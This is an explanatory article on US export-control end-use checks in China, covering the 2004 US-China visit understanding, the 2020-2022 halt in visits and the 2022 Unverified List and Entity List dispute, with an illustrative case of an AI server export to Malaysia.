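# US end-use checks in China and the 2022 Unverified List dispute

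## What an end-use check is and what it can show

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company or institution that is buying, or has bought, American technology. The officials verify that the buyer is what it claims to be and that the goods are in the declared location and used for the declared purpose. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these checks around the world. In mainland China it needs the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which declined or delayed checks for long periods. For years, BIS had kept a public list that included Chinese companies it could not check. In 2022 it added dozens more and warned of heavier restrictions if Beijing kept blocking visits. The same checks now also have to cover exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, which are sought after by smugglers.

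### BIS, its rules and its enforcement arm

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications) and some less sensitive military items. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for firms that trade with China, the rules apply to exports, to reexports from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within one foreign country. A server that an American firm ships to Shenzhen therefore stays "subject to the EAR" after it arrives, and the buyer may need US permission to sell it to another company in Shenzhen.

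Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, and many shipments need none. Engineers and analysts in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration branch evaluate license applications, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025). A separate branch, Export Enforcement, polices the rules and has both criminal and civil powers. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), its head, David Peters, told Congress about criminal indictments in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips and a $252 million civil settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials.

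At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Export Enforcement's Office of Enforcement Analysis decides whom to check and rates the result. Export control officers, whom BIS posts abroad, make most of the visits, but they usually do not choose the sites or have the final say on the rating. If a visit turns up signs of a violation, the matter goes to special agents of the Office of Export Enforcement, whose job, according to BIS's *Enforcement leadership*, is to investigate violations and stop illegal exports.

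### Checks before and after shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes a pre-license check before it decides on a license application. According to its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, the check is meant to test the company's bona fides, meaning its legitimacy and reliability as a recipient of US goods. There is no shipment to inspect yet, so the officer can only check whether the would-be buyer exists at the address, whether it does the business it describes, and whether such a business would plausibly want the item.

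A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have shipped, so the officer can look for the goods themselves. BIS can conduct one even if the exporter needed no license, so an officer may visit a foreign company that has never appeared in a license application.

### One check from start to finish

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which reviewed Russia-related checks, divides an end-use check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

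Export compliance specialists in the Office of Enforcement Analysis select targets for end-use checks by searching shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, users or destinations. An annual strategy sets their priorities, such as emerging technologies or regions of strategic concern. After a supervisor approves the selection, the specialist tries to get the license and its conditions, the bill of lading, the invoice and, if possible, a technical description or pictures of the product from the exporter. BIS does not require specialists to obtain these papers, but without them the officer has little to compare the goods against.

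The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company, or both, and the officer schedules the visit with the US embassy and the host government. In mainland China, MOFCOM becomes involved at this stage, and the company may learn that a visit is planned.

Officials conduct the inspection in person at the shipment's final destination. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report that draws on BIS briefings, they verify the party's bona fides and determine whether it received the item and whether it has since used the item up or reexported it. The officer collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends a rating.

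The specialist records all this in BIS's case-management system and passes it to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. BIS guidance gives the specialist ten days after receiving the officer's results if they are favorable and five if they are not, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which examined checks in China and Hong Kong. The last step, reporting, is whatever follow-up the rating requires.

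### Who makes the visits

BIS has eleven export control officer positions: two in Beijing, one in Hong Kong, two in Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. An analyst works from Ottawa. The officers are BIS special agents who join the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service on limited appointments. Besides making checks, they deal with local businesses and foreign government counterparts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a larger figure of 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas" in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), but did not break it down by job.

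Each officer covers a region, and their checks reached 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to findings in an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted. Many countries are outside these regions, and BIS covers them with what it calls Sentinel teams, pairs of agents who fly in from the United States and work through a list of sites. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that a team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week, and that BIS can get to such a country only every two to three years. If the two agents stay together and work a five-day week, they visit five or six sites a day, travel included. That is enough time to find out whether a company has an office and a warehouse, but it leaves little for going through the company's books.

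### The three ratings

A check ends with a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says a favorable rating means that the user is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations. The Senate investigators say it indicates that BIS detected no violation. The second wording is more accurate, since an officer who spends a morning on site can hardly confirm full compliance. A favorable rating requires no further action.

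An unfavorable rating means that there are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use of the item, diversion to another place or party, or false information given to BIS. The specialist must then add the parties to an internal watch list, so that future license applications involving them get a closer look, and open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether a violation took place and whether BIS should start a criminal or administrative case. Agents from the nearest field office will also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew. BIS may then refuse licenses or put the foreign party on one of its public lists. But an unfavorable rating only begins a case, and BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close one.

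An unverified rating means that the officer could not complete the check. The company may have refused to cooperate or kept the officer out of part of the site, or the officer may have been unable to find the company or establish what happened to the goods. Here too the specialist adds the parties to the watch list, and may also nominate them for the Unverified List, BIS's public list of foreign parties whose bona fides it could not confirm. Because nomination is optional, a company can have an unverified check on file and never appear on the list.

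Worldwide, about a quarter of checks end unfavorable or unverified, a BIS enforcement official told the Senate investigators in June 2024. Specialists pick the cases that look risky, so this figure cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary American exports go astray. It also combines checks that found a violation (unfavorable) with checks that an officer could not finish (unverified). Unfinished checks were the more common of the two among 676 Russia-related checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, for which the Office of Inspector General counted 94 unverified and 38 unfavorable.

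### An invented example: one AI server

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell several hundred servers with AI chips to a data-center company in Johor, Malaysia. The sale needs a license because, since November 2026, BIS has required one for advanced chips going to Malaysia unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group. BIS orders a pre-license check, and the officer from Singapore visits the company. The officer finds it at its registered address, with a hall containing racks and cooling, a power connection of about the right size, and engineers who can explain how they plan to use the servers. The officer recommends a favorable rating, and BIS grants the license.

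Two months after delivery, the officer returns for a post-shipment verification and picks out one server. It is in its rack with the chips inside, and its serial number matches the invoice. This rules out a buyer that exists only on paper, as well as the possibility that this server went straight from the port to somebody else. Both worries are realistic. Kessler told Congress of an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

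But a check shows only where the server was on the day of the visit. The company could move it the following week. A second visit would detect the move only if it came afterward, and that visit too would establish the server's location only for that day. Advance notice weakens the evidence further, because a company that knows the date can make sure the right machines are in the right racks when the officer arrives.

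Remote use is a harder problem because the server does not have to move. A customer anywhere can rent it and run programs on it over the internet. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data center with such chips needs a license if it later starts supplying significant volumes of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. So the Johor company could pass its post-shipment verification and break the rules a week later by signing up a large Chinese customer without a license,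 even though every server was still in its rack and every serial number matched.

An officer inspecting a server rack cannot see who is logged in. The officer can ask for contracts and usage records, and an honest company may well provide them. But these records come from the company itself, and the customer named on a contract may be renting on behalf of someone else. To establish who is using the chips, BIS would need to trace ownership and payments or have continuing access to technical records, and a site visit provides neither. Much the same problem would arise in Shenzhen, where the licensed buyer might be a genuine civilian firm while the person using the chips works for a military institute across town.

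These limits matter because BIS relies heavily on the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General called end-use checks the "primary mechanism" by which BIS verifies that nobody has diverted or misused an export. BIS objected, fairly, that they are only one part of its enforcement work, as it also has investigators, tips from informants and the power to fine. A visit answers most of what BIS wants to know about a machine tool, which is used where it is installed, but perhaps only half of what it wants to know about an AI server.

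### Why "unverified" is not a finding of guilt

Suppose that the Johor check never took place. The company might have ignored the officer's letters, with no data center at the address. Or the company might have been willing and the building there, but the host government never agreed to a date. Both checks may end up as unverified, but only the first gives BIS reason to suspect the company.

The Russia audit describes a case similar to the first version. A company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient of the goods was supposed to be. The export control officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List. That was reasonable, because a firm with something to hide has more reason than others to avoid a visit. Its silence is therefore some evidence that it diverted the goods, but not proof.

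When a government holds up visits to good and bad firms alike, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns nothing about any particular company. In questions and answers from 2002 about the Unverified List, BIS explained that it listed parties whom US officials had been unable to visit for reasons outside US control, and that this "raises questions" about them. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion. BIS can still justify caution, since it has to decide on the next license application with or without a visit. The Commerce Department warns companies that if BIS is prevented from making a check, they may face closer scrutiny or be placed on a restricted list. The company then bears the consequences of the missing evidence, even when the government decided to withhold it.

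## Why checks in China need Beijing's consent

BIS officers have law enforcement powers in the United States but none abroad. Under international law, a government may not investigate on another state's territory without that state's permission. The EAR still apply to American goods overseas, but they give an officer no right to enter the building where the goods are. BIS can make a visit a condition of a license and refuse the next license if the visit never happens. Both measures put pressure on the buyer, but the Chinese government may be the one preventing the visit.

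A Chinese company needs MOFCOM's permission to host a US end-use check. In October 2007 the ministry announced that Chinese entities may not host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A company in Suzhou that invited an American officer to inspect its machines without that permission would break the rule, even if its next license depended on the visit. BIS also had an arrangement on end-use checks with an Indian ministry, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Exports Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored* listed that arrangement among its concerns.

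### The first hundred checks

In 2000 the Commerce Department announced that BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, had completed its 100th end-use check in China. Amanda DeBusk, the head of export enforcement, said that reaching an agreement on the checks had taken more than 15 years and several administrations. The checks began only after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998 and averaged fewer than one a week. Most concerned high-performance computers. DeBusk praised the Chinese ministry's cooperation but said the process still needed improvement.

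GAO reported that until 2004 the Chinese government restricted the number and scope of post-shipment verifications, and BIS built up a backlog of checks it could not make.

### The 2004 understanding and its terms

The US and Chinese governments announced an "end-use visit understanding" on April 21, 2004, at a meeting of their Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade. The understanding was between the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), according to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a US summary of the meeting. It set new procedures for visits and provided for consultations when problems arose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) later described it as an exchange of letters.

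The text of the understanding is classified, so outsiders know its terms only from what officials and auditors have mentioned. A US official confirmed in 2022 that MOFCOM has to approve and schedule each visit. The understanding also relies on End-User Statements, which MOFCOM issues for particular shipments. Each statement names the importer, exporter and end user, and gives the intended use, quantity and value. Since 2007, US rules have required exporters to obtain one for most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000 (Federal Register, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, 2007). MOFCOM therefore already has a record of such a shipment when BIS asks to check it. Goods that need no license usually have no statement, and it is unclear how well the understanding covers them.

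Another term became widely known through a report that the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in December 2023. Checks in China must take place within 180 days of shipment, while officers elsewhere can generally make them for up to five years, according to a law firm's summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023). The gap is smaller in practice. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) found that BIS's criteria allowed specialists to go back five years, but that they actually picked shipments between one month and three years old. Even so, the 180-day limit matters a great deal for equipment that a factory will run for a decade. It also means that delay can prevent a check even if nobody refuses it. If BIS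 asks for a visit four months after shipment and the ministry takes three months to find a date, the deadline will have passed.

### Access from 2004 to 2009

Relations improved at first. In October 2004 Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, told reporters that his teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). He also said China stood to gain from cooperating, because BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it access than for those that did not. The finding of no diversions is weaker evidence than it sounds, since well-prepared dishonest buyers would also have passed the checks.

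Darryl Jackson, then head of export enforcement, told the U.S.-China Commission in 2006 that the understanding had cleared the old backlog. An officer at the embassy in Beijing was responsible for the checks and for dealing with MOFCOM. Jackson reported no refusals but said BIS was still working with the ministry to get checks done "in a timely manner." A month later the two governments were still calling for "full implementation" of the understanding, which suggests that some of what they had agreed in 2004 was not yet happening. They also set up a working group to meet twice a year.

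BIS had problems of its own. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* identified five China licenses that required a post-shipment verification and found that none had been done. Its published summary does not blame Beijing. It recommends that BIS's enforcement officers track such conditions, and it notes that nobody had done a technical review of the reports required by 11 other licenses. In Hong Kong, where BIS had its own officer, the inspector general found that BIS was checking goods that could have gone to the mainland without a license, at the expense of goods that needed one. The inspector general attributed this mainly to poor research and too little sharing of intelligence.

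BIS still made few visits compared with the number it had committed to. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment verification. GAO called the actual checks "limited," but the department would not let it publish the number, arguing that disclosure would help violators.

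In June 2007 the department tried to get a commitment from the companies themselves. Its Validated End-User program let pre-screened Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licenses if they accepted on-site reviews by US officials. Commerce approved the first five companies in October, before agreeing with Beijing on how the reviews would work. That month, MOFCOM announced its ban on hosting foreign officials without permission. It also asked Commerce to approve no more companies until the two sides agreed on terms. They reached a classified agreement in January 2009, after which reviews began, according to GAO. But the inspector general's 2020 audit found that BIS had made no on-site reviews under the program in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The audit did not report that China had refused any.

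### The halt from 2020 to 2022

Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, said in January 2024 that before an October 2022 policy change, China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that Matthew Axelrod, who headed export enforcement, told a Senate committee much the same in 2023.

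The halt in US end-use checks in China probably lasted from early 2020 to June 2022. Freifeld (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that an American officer inspected WuXi Biologics, a maker of drug ingredients, at the end of June 2022. WuXi Biologics (2022) later confirmed the check and said China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had helped coordinate it.

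Official counts do not reliably show whether visits to mainland China stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General listed 84 post-shipment verifications for fiscal 2020, 84 for 2021 and 62 for 2022, but these figures combine the mainland with Hong Kong, and some of the listed verifications never took place. There were 23 such verifications between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and BIS's managers learned of them only from the audit. The inspector general blamed poor oversight at BIS.

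### Refusal, delay or pandemic

People often use "obstruction" to describe three different situations. A ministry may refuse a visit that could have gone ahead, it may never set a date without actually refusing, or travel rules may prevent the officer from going even though the ministry is willing. Refusal would justify a penalty and slow scheduling would justify pressure, but if a pandemic prevented the visit, there was little to do except wait.

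The US account became harsher over time. When BIS added 33 parties to the Unverified List in February 2022, it said only that it could not complete checks for reasons outside the US government's control (Bureau of Industry and Security 2022). Axelrod called the listings a signal to Beijing about the importance of cooperation in scheduling. At the end of June, a Commerce Department official told a conference that China's zero-COVID rules accounted for most of the delay, although there had been some opportunities to make checks. "Covid aside," the official said, checks depended on the ministry agreeing to schedule them. By October, the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed was writing of "reported persistent refusals" to schedule checks in time, in *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China*. Kurland used the words "had not allowed" later still.

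WuXi Biologics said in a statement carried by Pharmaceutical Outsourcing (*WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement*, 2022) that COVID-19 had prevented routine verification of its equipment for two years, and that it would welcome an inspection at any time. It had expected one in April 2022, but an outbreak disrupted the plan. The company had reason to be tactful because it needed both American equipment and the ministry's permission. This is also the account of only one of the 33 listed parties.

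MOFCOM condemned the February listings and told Washington to correct its "wrongdoings" and return to cooperation. It did not respond when Reuters asked about the inspections in July, so its side of the scheduling dispute is largely missing.

The June 2022 statement is probably the best evidence, because a US official had good reason to blame Beijing and mostly did not. It supports travel limits as the main cause of the delays, with slow scheduling adding to them whenever the rules eased. Two other facts suggest some deliberate delay. BIS had a post in Beijing, so closed borders alone need not have stopped every visit. The check in Wuxi also went ahead while the zero-COVID rules were still in force, so those rules did not rule out every check. There is little evidence that Beijing refused checks outright before the February listings. Kurland's later words are consistent with this, since a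 ministry that never schedules a visit has not allowed it either. Settling the matter would require a dated record of BIS's requests and MOFCOM's replies.

The halt lasted so long that, if the 180-day limit applied strictly, almost everything shipped in 2020 and 2021 was too old to check by the end of June 2022. WuXi Biologics had been waiting two years for a check, so either the officer looked at a recent shipment or the two governments can waive the limit.

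### Beijing's case for consent

The argument for MOFCOM's control rests on sovereignty. An American officer who questions a company's managers and inspects its equipment is enforcing US law on Chinese soil, and China may decide whether to permit that. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese investigators inspect a factory in Ohio whenever they liked. In March 2008 a senior MOFCOM official told GAO that reviews of validated end users should follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. The ministry was objecting only to visits without agreed terms.

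From this point of view, the 2022 listings punished Chinese companies because China had used its right to decide who enters its factories. But the United States also has a sovereign right to decide what it sells to those factories, as Juster in effect said in 2004.

### The House majority's argument

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority objected to the terms of the checks themselves. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion blurs the line between commercial and military technology. Because a civilian buyer may pass technology to the armed forces, BIS cannot rely on the buyer's name and has to verify what happens to the goods. In China, however, BIS needs the government's approval and has only 180 days, so it cannot check "on its own terms and schedules," in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. The government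 can therefore block an awkward visit or delay it until the site is ready. The majority concluded that BIS could not conduct meaningful checks, and that the Commerce Department should renegotiate the terms or restrict exports further.

The facts about the terms seem sound, but a constrained check can still be meaningful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 buyers have diverted their goods. If surprise visits catch nine of them, about 1 percent of the remaining buyers are diverters. If advance notice lets six of the ten hide what they did, the visits still catch four, and the share of diverters among the remaining buyers falls from 10 percent to about 6. That is much worse than a surprise check but better than none. How much advance notice weakens a check depends on the goods. A company can borrow a rack of servers for a day, but it can hardly borrow a chip-making tool that takes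 weeks to install. The 180-day limit is harder to defend, because even a perfect visit in the fifth month can't detect diversion in the second year.

Another reply is that BIS can learn from a refusal. If a ministry approves most visits and blocks a few, the blocked sites stand out. Even a general halt, like the one from 2020 to 2022, helps BIS judge how much verification to expect when it decides on the next license.

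The majority's two remedies, a better agreement on visits and tighter restrictions, are also hard to reconcile. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department’s BIS* accuses the Chinese Communist Party of regularly violating its agreements, and urges officials to assume that any militarily useful item sent to China will reach the military. If so, a better agreement would be of little use, leaving only the restrictions. The majority thought the United States could afford these because the controlled exports in question made up about 1 percent of US exports to China in 2021. But a broad ban would also remove much of China's reason to admit inspectors. A longer time limit would be a more modest request and would fix the clearest defect.

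As of late 2026, there is no confirmation that Washington has obtained any such change. The text is secret, so the two governments could have amended it without saying so. Congress is still asking about the checks. A law that President Trump signed requires the Commerce Department to report to two congressional committees each year on end-use checks and certain license applications, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee posted a proposed amendment that would order a review of China's military-civil fusion strategy, including how reliable end-use checks are.

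## The 2022 Unverified List dispute

BIS cannot force MOFCOM to schedule a visit, but it can make trade harder for companies that have not been visited by adding them to the Unverified List. It did this in February 2022 and again in October, when it also set a deadline. The dispute is about whether this was fair to the companies and whether it led to more checks.

### What the two lists do

When BIS started the Unverified List in 2002, the list only alerted exporters to "red flags", warning signs to look into before shipping. The list now has legal force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022), the October rule, describes three effects. Exporters may not use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without an individual license. If the goods need no license, the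 exporter must first get a signed statement from the listed party giving the intended use and promising to follow the EAR and cooperate with end-use checks. Exporters must also file an electronic record of every shipment of physical goods, however small.

These requirements do not ban sales to listed companies. An American firm can still sell a listed Chinese company spare parts that need no license, as long as it collects the statement and files the record. If the firm used to send a controlled pump under a license exception, it must now apply for a license and wait. In the statement, the buyer promises to cooperate with visits, but a Chinese company is not allowed to host them without MOFCOM's permission.

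The Entity List is much harsher than the Unverified List. Each entry specifies which American items need a license and how BIS will treat applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, down to ordinary office equipment, and carry a presumption of denial.

The two lists also differ in who makes decisions about them. A single BIS official, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, decides whether to take a party off the Unverified List, based on the party's proof of its bona fides. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds parties to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

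### From February to October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 33 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on February 8, 2022. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) names an aircraft-engine company, a laboratory at Hunan University, several small optics firms, the chip-making equipment manufacturer Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, and two units of WuXi Biologics. China's Ministry of Commerce protested the same day.

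Investors reacted more strongly than the legal effects warranted. WuXi Biologics' shares fell more than 25 percent in a day, wiping out HK$77 billion ($9.9 billion) of market value, Rappler reported. Its chief executive, Chris Chen, told investors that the factories concerned were already built and no longer needed much new American hardware. Shares in Hymson, a maker of laser equipment, fell more than 7 percent after BIS listed one of its units.

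On October 7 BIS added 31 more parties, all in China, and removed nine it had verified. The additions included universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' chemistry institute and the state-owned company Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* describes YMTC as China's largest maker of flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. Seven of the nine removed parties had been on the list only since February, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Also on October 7, BIS issued its broad controls on chips and chip-making equipment for China, so the ministry had several American measures to respond to at once.

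### The October rule and the Axelrod memo

In the February rule, BIS said it used the milder Unverified List because there "may not be sufficient information" to put a company on the Entity List when a foreign government does not respond to a request for a check. In October, BIS changed the test for the Entity List in section 744.11 of the EAR.

The section already covered companies that posed a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The amendment added that a company may pose such a risk through circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a host government's sustained lack of cooperation that prevents BIS from checking compliance. A missing check, which might not have justified an Entity listing in February, could now be the reason for one. BIS referred to "sustained and deliberate" prevention when it explained the change, but the amended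 text does not require the government to act deliberately. A ministry's inability to arrange visits during an epidemic might therefore also meet the test.

The same day, Matthew Axelrod issued a memo, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", that added a timetable. If the government has prevented a check 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass after the listing without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. This second process can start as early as 120 days after the request, and the committee still has to vote before the company is added.

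The timetable also fits within the 180 days that China allows for a check. If BIS requests a check within two months of shipment, both periods can end while a visit is still possible under the 2004 terms.

For parties already on the Unverified List, the second period began on October 7 and ended on December 6, 2022. But Akin Gump pointed out that nobody outside BIS could tell which parties this covered. BIS gave the same reason for listing all 31, that it could not complete a check for reasons outside US control. That might mean that a ministry had not cooperated or that officials could not find the company. A company could therefore be two months from the start of Entity List proceedings without knowing it.

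### Listing a company for its government's conduct

BIS argued that end-use checks can reveal missing goods and give buyers who expect a visit less reason to divert them. If a government blocks visits for long enough, BIS loses both protections. The next shipment then becomes riskier even if the buyer is honest, because BIS cannot verify the buyer's honesty.

The objection is that this punishes companies that have done nothing wrong and cannot fix the problem. A Chinese company that obeys MOFCOM's ban on unauthorized visits may lose its American suppliers. Large state-owned firms may be able to press the ministry to schedule a check, but a small optics maker in Hubei probably cannot.

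Defenders of the policy reply that companies are put on the Entity List because of risk, not fault. A listing is not a conviction, and no foreign company has a right to American goods. They argue that the US can restrict exports to a company it can't check without accusing it of wrongdoing, just as a bank can refuse a loan to a borrower whose accounts it can't see.

That reply is sound, but it explains only part of the policy. If blocked visits make exports riskier, they do so for every similar buyer in the country, not only for those BIS asked about. The risk also does not jump on the sixtieth day. A deadline makes more sense as pressure on a government, and Axelrod described it that way in December, when he said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) that there are "real consequences" when a host government persists in preventing a check. BIS applies that pressure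 through the companies. This is easier to defend if a company can get off the list quickly once its government gives way. That is usually possible with the Unverified List, but it is harder with the Entity List, where removal requires a unanimous vote.

### WuXi Biologics and YMTC

WuXi Biologics is the objectors' best example. The officer who visited its Wuxi unit in June 2022 evidently found nothing disqualifying, since BIS removed the unit on October 7. By then it had spent eight months on the list, more than three of them after the check. Three days after the removal, WuXi Biologics said its Shanghai unit was still trying to arrange a visit, with the December deadline approaching. BIS cleared that unit on December 16. Both units turned out to be legitimate, and by the company's account only the pandemic had kept the officers away. Still, the listing hurt the company more through its share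 price than through the rules, and WuXi Biologics said its business would not be affected.

BIS put YMTC on the Entity List because of the company's own likely conduct, not its government's, although the timing fits the new policy. BIS had put YMTC on the Unverified List on October 7 and added it to the Entity List on December 16, 70 days later. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), published in the Federal Register, says that the reasons were "not related to the prevention of an end-use check." It cites a risk that YMTC would divert goods to companies already on the Entity List, including the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. BIS could have made this charge under the old test. The rule gives no details of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it was. BIS imposed a license requirement for all items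 subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

In December 2022, BIS removed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment from the Unverified List after verifying its bona fides. On the same day, the End-User Review Committee added the company to the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernization. The two decisions are compatible because a check can confirm that a company is what it says it is and has the goods it bought, even if the US government objects to what the company does.

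### Who came off the list

The December 2022 rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2022), removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because BIS had verified them. Axelrod's statement that day counted 25, probably because he was counting only companies that had left the restricted lists altogether, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had not. The figures below therefore come from the rules, and they leave out YMTC, which only moved from one list to the other.

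| Date of rule | Chinese parties removed | Chinese parties added the same day |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | 9 | 31 |
| December 16, 2022 | 26 | 0 |
| August 22, 2023 | 27 | 0 |
| December 19, 2023 | 4 | 13 |
| July 3, 2024 | 6 | 8 |
| October 16, 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| April 25, 2025 | 3 | 5 |

Most of the 76 removals came in the first year. The August 2023 rule removed the most, 27 Chinese parties (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Later, additions outnumbered removals. On one day in December 2023, BIS removed four Chinese parties (Visual Compliance, *Removals from the Unverified List*, 2023) and added 13 others (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Unverified List*, 2023). The 2024 changes were smaller (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*; Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2024). BIS also lists companies that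 it cannot find or that cannot produce the goods, so new additions do not by themselves show that MOFCOM had become less helpful.

The United States treated Russia differently. In December 2022 the committee moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List, including a branch of a state port company and a maker of microelectronics, saying that the Russian government had prevented checks for 60 days or more. BIS set a policy of denial for their license applications. By January 2024 it had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Kevin Kurland. In the December rules, the committee moved no Chinese party to the Entity List for a blocked check, although the deadline had passed ten days earlier.

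BIS applied the same test to both countries, but Russia had less reason to cooperate than China. The United States had already cut off most sensitive exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little trade left to protect by admitting American officers. Chinese companies still bought a great deal from the United States, much of it without a license, and could lose that trade if they were added to the Entity List.

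### Whether the policy worked

Officials said the October 2022 policy had improved China's cooperation with end-use checks. In December 2022, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, described a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM and credited the policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). By mid-2023, Axelrod had told the Senate that more than 90 checks had been completed since October, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* reported. In January 2024, Kurland testified that the total for the policy's first year was over 130, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

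The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General gives a longer series for post-shipment verifications.

| Fiscal year | Verifications, mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2023 almost coincides with the policy's first year. The number of checks nearly quadrupled. But the series includes Hong Kong and 23 checks that never took place, and it leaves out pre-license checks, which the officials may have counted.

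The two sets of figures still allow a rough comparison. If the mainland allowed no checks in fiscal 2021, nearly all of that year's 84 must have been in Hong Kong. If Hong Kong had about as many in 2023, that leaves about 154 for the mainland, which is not far from Kurland's figure. Checks on the mainland therefore do seem to have increased greatly.

The cause is harder to establish. Checks had resumed before the policy existed. The officer visited WuXi Biologics in June, and BIS must have verified all nine parties it removed on October 7 before publishing the rule. The February listings may have helped by giving companies and the ministry a reason to arrange visits, since seven of the nine came from that group. Pandemic restrictions were also easing, at least between outbreaks. Axelrod praised China's cooperation in September 2024 and dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns,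 according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

The names in the rules are better evidence for the policy than the totals. By December 16, BIS had cleared 11 of the 31 parties it added on October 7. It presumably checked them in those ten weeks, since it was unlikely to list parties it had just verified. WuXi's Shanghai unit brings the total to at least 12. In the eight months before October, BIS cleared only seven of the 33 parties added in February. China did not drop most of its zero-COVID rules until December 7, so the end of those rules cannot explain much of the increase.

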